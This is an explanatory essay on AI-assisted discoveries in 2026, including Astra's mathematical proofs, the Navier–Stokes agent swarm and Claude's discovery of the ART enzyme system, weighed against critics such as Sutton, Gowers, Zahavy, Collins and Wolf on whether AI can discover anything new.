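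One result concerns groups, which are collections of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is "sofic" if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of it as closely as anyone likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every group was sofic until Astra constructed one that is not (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Another result concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. The problem is to find the largest number of points possible without a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. With two colours, five points are possible if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals are blue. Replacing each point with a new group of five, and using two more colours inside the groups, gives 25 points with four colours. Repeating this gives 5^(k/2) points, or nearly 10 million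 with 20 colours. Astra proved that the maximum grows faster than any exponential function of k.

The list also includes proofs of general statements. Ehrhart's volume conjecture gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number point inside it. In two dimensions, this maximum is an area of 4.5. Astra proved the conjecture in every dimension.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement what tools Astra could use during the search or what tested its ideas. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The Lean versions have no missing steps. The Lean check came too late to guide the search, but it could still have filtered the results if OpenAI tried other problems and left out arguments that failed.

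OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, though Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent money on but failed to solve.

### Gowers on what language models do well

A few days later, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved were solved by counterexamples. This might suggest that models are especially good at finding counterexamples, but Gowers had trouble defining what counts as one.

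The obvious definition of a counterexample, an object that breaks a general rule, is too broad. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, the theorem states that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, so N is a counterexample to the claim that no such number exists. Nobody describes the theorem this way, because the hard part is finding the three primes, not N.

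In 1981, Efim Gluskin proved a statement with much the same logical form. He showed that in every dimension there are two geometric spaces that differ about as much as two such spaces can. Mathematicians regard this as finding an example, because the hard part is finding the two spaces. The logical form of a statement therefore doesn't determine whether proving it counts as finding an example.

Whether a result counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed every group was sofic, so he would call Astra's group the first example of a non-sofic group rather than a counterexample. He had once worked on the colouring problem and had weakly expected the answer that Astra proved, but for people who expected an exponential formula, the result was a counterexample.

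Proving almost any theorem also involves searching for an object with certain properties. A proof may require finding a stronger statement that is easier to prove, or a property that links two others. If models were good at all such searches, they should be equally good at proving theorems.

Gowers's tentative explanation is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. They should therefore do best when the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily very original ones, until one works. People may still be better at studying a problem in depth until they find a surprising idea. He found some support for this in experts' reactions. They were often amazed at first, then decided that a specialist could have found the solution with a small hint.

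A model can easily test a claim on a stock of standard examples. It is harder for a model to leave the example undefined, start proving that it has the desired property, and work out from the proof what the example must be like. That method requires a sense of whether the work is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose", according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He described a model that kept reducing a problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had done so five times without obvious progress.

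Sensing which approaches are promising is a kind of evaluation that a proof checker can't provide. Lean can confirm that ten steps are valid even if none of them helps to prove the result. AlphaProof has a simple version of this sense, since it learned to estimate how many steps remain in a proof. Gowers suspects that models learn it poorly by imitating published proofs, because those leave out the dead ends. A fast model also has little need to learn when to give up. He suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends.

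This supports Sutton's view that examples of finished work are a poor substitute for experience. But Gowers did not claim that the gap was permanent, and he would consider it closed when a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 one that put a much tighter limit on the size of cap sets, the problem on which FunSearch later set a record.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at a blowup.

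OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announces a proof that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is set moving by a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out, becoming smaller and faster. Its energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. As a rough illustration, if a region's width, height and length all halve while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy halves.

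The proof came from a large group of agents that ran on an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. OpenAI's staff guided the search in several stages:

1. On 1 September, they gave different groups of agents different versions of the open Millennium problems, along with some easier problems. Some groups tried to prove that a Navier–Stokes blowup was impossible, and others that it could happen.
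2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They proved a blowup without any outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.
3. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.
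5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

These stages resemble FunSearch, which also kept separate populations and spread the best results among them. But FunSearch could score every program automatically, while no simple formula can score an unfinished proof. The agents could test calculations by running code, but OpenAI did not say whether they used a proof checker during the search. Much of the evaluation must have come from the agents' judgement, Codex's choice of insights, and the staff's decisions about where to send the agents.

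Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is roughly a thousand times the reported token cost of the August solutions, and it paid for a great deal of variation. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes.

The central idea came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed a way of producing blowups from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution to the equations. They combined these layers into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to meet the conditions of the prize. The remaining problem was to make it smooth.

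Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had already done this for the Euler equations, with much help from language models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI turned to this approach after hearing rumours of their work. OpenAI confirmed that rumours had prompted its effort, but denied that its staff or agents had seen the unpublished work. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The AI completed a difficult programme whose direction people had chosen.

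### Navier–Stokes without an outside force

Many experts state the problem without the outside force because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup happens. The September proof, however, depended on the force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that it was unclear whether the method could work without the force, and that some mathematicians might regard the solution as a loophole.

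On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of unforced blowup for the Euler equations. AI contributed heavily to both proofs, and both have versions that a computer can check. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed them that month in a post titled *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…*.

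How people and models share the work in such a collaboration matters more for Sutton's claim than the final check. In their earlier work on the Euler equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge chose an approach others had developed and used language models to extend it. Buckmaster called the first proof a model produced "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean confirmed the result. The two mathematicians then worked through the proof to understand why the result was true. A language model had supplied a difficult argument, while people had chosen the direction and explained the result.

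### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians study them with the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only when the input's real part is 1/2. If true, this limits how irregularly the primes are distributed. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for counting them is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

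In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, although Claude had produced a significant result on a related problem. In early October, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis that covers many functions similar to the zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that OpenAI also released a proof that these functions have no "Landau–Siegel zeros", hypothetical zeros that would have greatly disrupted the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville, who had worked on that question for decades, found the proof "quite emotional".

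In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a general statement about infinitely many zeros. The two October results are also theorems in the ordinary sense. The pattern Gowers described in August, in which the most famous results were counterexamples, had therefore ended within three months. This doesn't settle whether models had acquired the instinct he thought they lacked, because he judged that by how surprising a proof's method is, not by how famous the problem is.

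Mathematicians soon found simpler proofs that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Ben Green developed an elegant one in conversations with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used AI to adapt Green's proof and reduced it to three pages. Bryce Kerr wrote another. He generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of such a proof, then fills in the details himself. A correct proof can therefore still need a lot of selection, as people and models work out which parts are necessary.

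### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solved the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operations that move the points of a space in a regular way, as a rotation does. When a globe spins, every point on the line through its poles stays on that line, so mathematicians call the line invariant. The question was whether every operation of a certain kind, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must leave some smaller part of the space invariant, other than the single point at the centre.

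The paper gives a counterexample, an operation that leaves no such part invariant. According to a December post on the Spanish-language mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The counterexample fits Gowers's pattern better than the Riemann hypothesis does. But checking the finished argument doesn't show how many other constructions the model tried, or how it rejected them.

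### Sutton's explanation of AI's success in mathematics

In the August interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that AI can handle mathematics for the same reason it can handle Go. In both, "we know the model", meaning the rules that determine what follows from each move. The rules of Go determine the position after a stone is played, and Lean can work out what remains to be proved after each step in mathematics. Sutton thinks the great unsolved problem is to build a system that learns how its world works and then plans with what it has learned. He said he knew of no system that does this.

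This explains much of mathematics' advantage over experimental science. A program can follow a million lines of argument without building any equipment, and if it applies the rules correctly, it will always be right about what follows from them. A biologist usually has to run an experiment to learn what a new drug does to a cell.

The explanation fits AlphaProof fully, because Lean gave it the result of every step. It fits the unit distance proof less well, because the model worked in ordinary mathematical language and OpenAI mentioned no program that gave it the result of each step. The model must have learned in training what follows from a step and then used that knowledge to look for a proof, which is at least close to what Sutton said no system had done.

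Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed made the claim easier to defend by qualifying it. He said that no system had made a novel discovery using abstractions it had discovered for itself. The unit distance proof used number systems that people had invented, and the forced Navier–Stokes proof built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade. A model that invented a new kind of mathematical object and used it to solve an old problem would be stronger evidence against Javed's version.

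Mathematicians knew the rules of valid argument throughout the decades they spent on these problems, so the rules alone were not enough to find the proofs. The rules make it possible to recognise a finished proof, but finding one in a realistic number of attempts also takes good suggestions for what to try and some judgement about unfinished work. Models learned at least part of both from human mathematics.

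### The broad claim and the narrow claim

The unit distance proof is enough to refute the broad claim that generative AI cannot make novel discoveries. A language model correctly answered a famous open question without being told which approach to use, and most experts had expected the opposite answer. The later results make the proof much harder to dismiss as a fluke. The proof is still a novel discovery even though it builds on the work of earlier mathematicians, because human proofs do too.

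None of these results tests the narrow claim that a model trained only on examples cannot discover anything when nothing checks its output. The leading models of 2026 were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The Navier–Stokes agents could also run code and criticise one another's work, and OpenAI's staff redirected them as results came in. Sutton's theory predicts that systems like these can make discoveries.

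The unit distance model comes closest to a pure generative model because it apparently worked without outside tests. If it rejected bad ideas in its own chain of thought, an external verifier is not always necessary during a search. But OpenAI described it as a reasoning model, so it was probably trained with RLVR. It may have learned to judge its ideas from human examples, RLVR, or both, and the published proof doesn't show which.

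It is also unclear how much selecting people did afterwards. Wood warned that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. If only one in 100 of a model's proofs is correct, the people who identify it do much of the selecting, but if 90 are correct, they do very little. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many Erdős problems the model had failed to solve or how many false proofs it had offered, if any.

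Epoch AI argues that a benchmark can avoid most such problems by fixing the list of questions in advance, disclosing the conditions and reporting every result. To test Sutton's narrow claim, researchers could give such a list to a base model and to the same model after reinforcement learning, allow neither to use tools, and count only the first answer to each question. If the base model succeeded, that would be strong evidence against him. If only the trained model succeeded, that would support his emphasis on evaluation, but it would also show that a model can use what it learned from past evaluation to solve problems nobody has solved before.

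## Discoveries in natural science and the dispute over what counts

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checkers that make testing easy in mathematics. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A laboratory that spent two months on each of 3,500 candidates, one after another, would need nearly 600 years. An AI system in biology therefore has to do most of its selection before any experiment begins, using the kind of judgement Sutton thinks supervised learning cannot provide.

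### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from a molecular biology group and laboratory it had set up that spring. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with only high-level direction from its scientists.

The system occurs in the DNA of jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring partner gene, and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Bacteria with CRISPR store DNA fragments from past viruses between the repeats and use RNA copies of those fragments to guide a protein to matching DNA. Anthropic's team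 named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, but nobody yet knows what it does.

The researchers wrote a single brief asking agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases. The agents then ran the search themselves. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

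The brief asked about partner genes and did not mention repeats. A Chinese article, DeepTech深科技's *Claude自主发现类CRISPR新酶系统* (2026), follows the agents' route to them:

1. An agent noticed an unknown gene that kept appearing next to one kind of reverse transcriptase. The gene turned out to belong to the phage's ordinary machinery for making RNA, so the agent rejected it as a partner.
2. The agent still found the enzyme odd. It resembled those in retrons, which bacteria normally use to defend themselves against phages, yet this one was inside a phage.
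3. The reviewing agent pointed out that retron enzymes usually work with a piece of RNA encoded just upstream, and suggested looking there.
4. Another agent found a gap of more than 900 bases (DNA letters) upstream of related enzymes. It read 2,900 bases of raw sequence and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".
5. It asked itself whether this was a CRISPR-like array, then searched the literature for evidence against the idea. A script it wrote counted 14 copies of a 16-base repeat, separated by stretches of 100 to 200 bases that all differed. Nothing known matched, so it filed a report.

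The agents proposed explanations, tested them and kept the one that survived, much as Sutton says a discoverer must. But the agent made the crucial observation by reading the sequence, before running any test on it. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues traced this observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. According to DeepTech, these signals were inactive before the array, became active around the third copy, and mostly vanished when the researchers shuffled the letters within each copy. They seem to be the same signals that respond to repetition in ordinary text. Training a model to predict the next token favors detecting repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Pre-training therefore probably supplied the skill that mattered most, although Mythos 5 is not a pure generative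 model and the agents had tools throughout.

Finding repeats in DNA is a medium-difficulty programming exercise, as someone joked on social media, but only once somebody has chosen the sequence and said to look for repeats. The standard programs for finding CRISPR arrays would have missed ART's, because by default they accept gaps of at most 50 or 60 bases between repeats, and ART's gaps run from 120 to 220. Biologists had come close in 2021, when they published the genome of a phage called MarsHill. They labelled one of these enzymes and suspected that there was an RNA upstream of it, but did not report an array. A test with fixed criteria detects only the kinds of novelty its designers expected, which is a problem for any account of discovery that relies on a clear measure of success.

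The discovery also owed something to luck. The researchers reran the search ten times, and the agents missed the array of repeats every time. They found the right location in nearly every run but never read the raw DNA upstream. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time, so the result doesn't show whether success is uncommon or extremely rare. In a separate test, researchers pasted the sequence directly into the prompt, and the strongest models recognised the array more than 90% of the time. When the researchers instead supplied the sequence as a file along with analysis tools, the rate fell to as low as 32%, because the models often ran the tools without reading the sequence.

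### What people did

Mythos 5 compared the 19 reports in pairs and ranked the one on ART third. A human researcher chose it from those near the top. People then worked with Claude to establish that ART was a distinct family. They found 95 members, 28 of which had visible arrays of 3 to 21 copies of the repeat.

A Claude session found experimental evidence in data that Chinese researchers had published in 2022 on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNA from the array made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA, and it came in short pieces with fixed ends. Anthropic's scientists then put synthetic copies of that phage's ART DNA into *E. coli*, grew one culture for each of two constructs, sequenced the short RNAs, and found similar pieces.

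DeepTech notes that this was the only laboratory experiment in the preprint. It confirmed that cells read the array and produce distinct RNAs from it. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system does anything for the phage. The team suspects that ART works like a retron with a set of RNAs instead of one, perhaps so that it can respond to different triggers, but nobody has tested this.

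### What biologists made of it

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Yoshizumi Ishino came across the CRISPR repeats in *E. coli* in 1987, but biologists took another 20 years to show experimentally that CRISPR was an immune system, and gene editing came later still. However, none of that work could have started until someone noticed the repeats.

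Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive. DeepTech quotes him calling the work an exciting example of AI agents taking part in biological discovery and saying that such arrays deserve further study. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Brian Hie's group at Stanford posted a preprint about arrays of RNAs beside an unrelated group of reverse transcriptases. The group had used a language model trained on genomes, and it reported that the RNAs can serve as templates for making DNA, the step missing from Anthropic's study. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Stanford researchers had previously found systems similar in some respects.

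The most serious challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He told *The New York Times* that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing, and had regularly used Claude in its research for the last three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work. According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that the company's biology team had no access to records of that input.

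If Mestre's team found ART first but none of its work reached the model, Claude made the same discovery independently, as human scientists often do. If the conversations reached the training data, the agent may have partly recalled the discovery, and the case would fit Sutton's view that what comes from the data isn't novel. The search record is some evidence against this. The agents arrived at the array through a rejected candidate, and a model that had learned about ART would presumably not have ignored the upstream DNA in ten further searches. But the conversations could still have had a weaker influence, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule that out.

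### Cases with a clearer division of labour

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a simpler test of Claude's abilities in biology. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed small proteins to stick to particular target proteins. The designs worked on 14 of 15 targets. Two external laboratories tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and Claude's designs beat those of human experts in some cases.

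Here Claude produced the designs and outside laboratories measured whether they worked. How much selection the laboratories did depends on how many designs they tested for each target. If they tested 50 per target and each had only a 5% chance of binding, they would still expect at least one to bind for about 14 targets out of 15. If they tested one per target, Claude and its tools would have done nearly all the selection.

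Another system, Robin, went through more than one round of testing. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, described it in *Nature* in May 2026. Two of Robin's agents search the scientific literature and a third analyses laboratory data. The researchers asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed further drugs. One of these was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma treatment, which increased the ability of cells in a dish to take up debris. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out why.

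| | Proposed the candidates | Ran the laboratory tests | What the tests established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Claude agents | Anthropic's scientists | Cells make distinct short RNAs from the array |
| Protein binders | Claude | Two external laboratories | Designs bound to 14 of 15 targets |
| Robin | Robin's agents | Human researchers | Ripasudil helped cells in a dish take up debris |

People set the goal in all three cases. Robin comes closest to Sutton's description of discovery, because the results of one round of experiments shaped the next round of ideas. It also had the most clearly useful aim, though a result in a dish is a long way from a treatment that helps patients.

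### Zahavy on abduction

Some critics think better testing would not be enough. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack abduction, the ability to form new hypotheses that explain puzzling observations. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished abduction from deduction and induction. A doctor who knows that a disease causes fever can deduce that an infected patient will have a fever, while one who sees fever in hundreds of infected patients can infer by induction that the disease causes it. A doctor who proposes a previously unknown disease to explain a strange fever is using abduction.

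Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because there was so little error in the old theory to point to the new one. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the motions of the planets almost perfectly. Its best-known failure was Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, further each century than the theory predicts. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so this is an error of roughly one part in 12 million.

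A system that only tried to reduce that error would have had much easier options than a new theory of space and time. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet near the Sun, the same kind of explanation that had led him to Neptune. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This change accounts for Mercury's orbit, but astronomers later used the Moon's motion to rule it out.

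Einstein started from a different puzzle. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. In a closed lift accelerating through empty space, a dropped ball would fall to the floor as it does on Earth. If nothing inside the lift can distinguish acceleration from gravity, gravity must affect everything as acceleration does. A beam of light crossing an accelerating lift appears to curve, so gravity must bend light. Eight years later this line of thought led him to a theory in which mass curves space and time. It gave the right figure for Mercury.

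Sutton and Zahavy therefore place the weakness in different steps. Sutton holds that generative models produce variations but don't evaluate them, while Zahavy holds that the variations themselves are inadequate, because a test can rule out a bad theory but can't generate a good one. There are so many possible theories that blind guesses would almost never include general relativity, however good the test was.

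A reasonable answer for Sutton is that a test can measure more than prediction errors. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts Einstein's 1905 theory that nothing travels faster than light. Einstein could see that contradiction without any new data. He also needed testing to reach the final theory. A 1913 version gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and he eventually abandoned it. This process looks like variation, evaluation and selective retention over eight years, though it doesn't explain where his first idea came from.

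Zahavy's claim is also too strong if it covers all abduction. The agent that found repeats in phage DNA proposed an explanation for them, and Robin proposed a mechanism for a disease. Both explanations were of kinds that biologists already use, whereas Einstein had to change what "gravity" meant. These cases are therefore much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that models can't come up with explanations of a fundamentally new kind.

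A model with an early cut-off date could refute Sutton's claim by proposing something like Einstein's equivalence principle without help. Demis Hassabis suggested a 1911 cut-off for his test, but a model that knew everything published by then would have Einstein's 1907 idea in its training data, along with his 1911 paper on the bending of light. It could show that it can finish general relativity, but not that it can come up with the idea the theory started from, so the data should stop in 1906. The researchers would also have to leave the falling lift out of the prompt, unlike Michael Hla, who gave it to his vintage model.

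### Collins on language and community

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, argues that frontier science needs a community that invents new language. A language model learns from how people already use words, but scientists at the frontier haven't yet agreed what to call things or how to tell them apart. They work this out by arguing, visiting one another's laboratories and trying to repeat one another's results, and much of this never reaches print. In the 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone, and that all of them needed contact with someone who had already built one.

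Collins's work on gravitational waves raises a harder problem for Sutton. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected these waves, which are faint ripples in space, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector works, physicists need to know whether it should be finding waves, and they need a working detector to know that. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Physicists broke it by arguing for years about which experiments to trust, and most of them decided against Weber.

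Sutton treats evaluation as something a system either has or lacks. Collins holds that scientists at the frontier of a field must first agree on what counts as a good test. ART is a small example of this. Anthropic's team named the family, but biologists still have to decide whether ART and Stanford's arrays are two versions of the same thing or evolved separately, and which experiment would settle the question.

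A defender of AI could answer that agents can form communities too. Thousands of agents exchanged messages during OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, and in Anthropic's search one agent's remark about retrons led another to the right stretch of DNA. But the Navier–Stokes agents already agreed on what a proof is, and the biology agents used human categories throughout. Models can also join human communities, as when scientists discuss unpublished results with them, and may pick up new terms before those terms appear in journals.

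A group of agents would provide strong evidence against Collins's view if they developed a new concept, worked out how to measure it, and convinced outside scientists to adopt it because it improved their experiments. The concept and its meaning would have to come from the agents' own work, not from a human interpreter, because Collins thinks models can't supply the meaning themselves.

### Wolf on obedient models

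In his 2025 essay "The Einstein AI Model", Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted that current methods would produce "yes-men on servers". He was answering Amodei, who had written of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wolf had been an excellent student but found that this did not make him a great researcher. He argued that a great scientist asks questions nobody else has thought of, or doubts what everyone else believes, instead of giving the answers a teacher expects, as a good student does.

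Sutton complains that nothing tests a generative model's output. Wolf's concern applies even to models that developers test thoroughly, because the tests may reward the wrong thing. Benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, and training on people's preferences encourages answers that people like. More evaluation of this kind could make a model less likely to contradict its users. The experiments on research ideas give Wolf some support. Models proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did, and a strong model given odd inventions to develop tended to make them more conventional.

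The unit distance proof is the clearest evidence against Wolf, since the model contradicted most experts without being told to. Agents in the ART search also departed from their brief, creating 98 of the 119 tasks themselves, and the agent that found the array was pursuing a question no researcher had asked. But Wolf could point out that people chose both the conjecture and the subject of the search, and that ART contradicts no established theory.

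One correct objection wouldn't settle the matter, because a model that disagreed with everything would sometimes be right. Researchers could instead ask a model to name accepted claims in some field that it thinks are false, record its answers, and test them. Suppose 2% of the field's accepted claims are false and the model objects to 20 of them. If half of its objections held up, it would be doing far better than chance, and it would be hard to call it a yes-man. Its willingness to disagree would be worth very little if none did.

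### Who made the discovery

Anthropic's announcement credits Claude with discovering ART, and the press largely did the same. The subheading of Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, says the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own". *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, objected to presenting AI systems as discoverers instead of as tools like microscopes or supercomputers. The magazine considered narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few to be legitimate scientific work, and found it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could do it. Asking whether Claude itself made a discovery hides this, because it allows only two verdicts, breakthrough or failure.

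The agents did more than a microscope does, since they decided which candidates to examine, identified one as odd and searched the literature for reasons to doubt the finding. But "mostly on its own" overstates their role, because people chose reverse transcriptases as the subject, picked the report that Claude had ranked third, helped to define the family and ran the experiment. Other people had spent decades collecting the DNA sequences and working out what CRISPR and retrons do, and no one could have interpreted the array without that knowledge.

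One way to divide the credit is to ask what would have happened without each contributor. Without the agents, Anthropic's team would probably not have looked at this stretch of DNA. Without the people, the report would have remained one of 19, with no laboratory evidence behind it. Both contributions were necessary, so by this test each side could claim the whole discovery. The test is therefore more useful for identifying contributors who made no difference than for ranking those who did.

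This would be less of a problem for Sutton, because he accepts that a person's choice can complete a discovery. He could credit ART to Claude, its harness and Anthropic's scientists together and deny only that the system was fully autonomous.

Taking credit for a paper also means taking responsibility for it. Yoon and colleagues' preprint lists six human authors and no AI, whereas Claude signed Anthropic's paper on the invariant subspace problem. Readers can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, but readers of a biology paper usually have to trust that someone grew the right bacteria and reported the failures. A model that did not take part in the lab work can't confirm that.

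Some of the disagreement arises because "discovery" can mean either describing something first or explaining what it does. Claude was apparently the first to produce a published description of the repeats, whatever Mestre's team knew privately, but nobody has yet explained their function. Harrington suggested that AI companies save the word for a fundamentally new biological mechanism, so that people will appreciate its importance when an AI finds one. By that standard, nobody has yet discovered ART, and whoever works out its function will get the credit.
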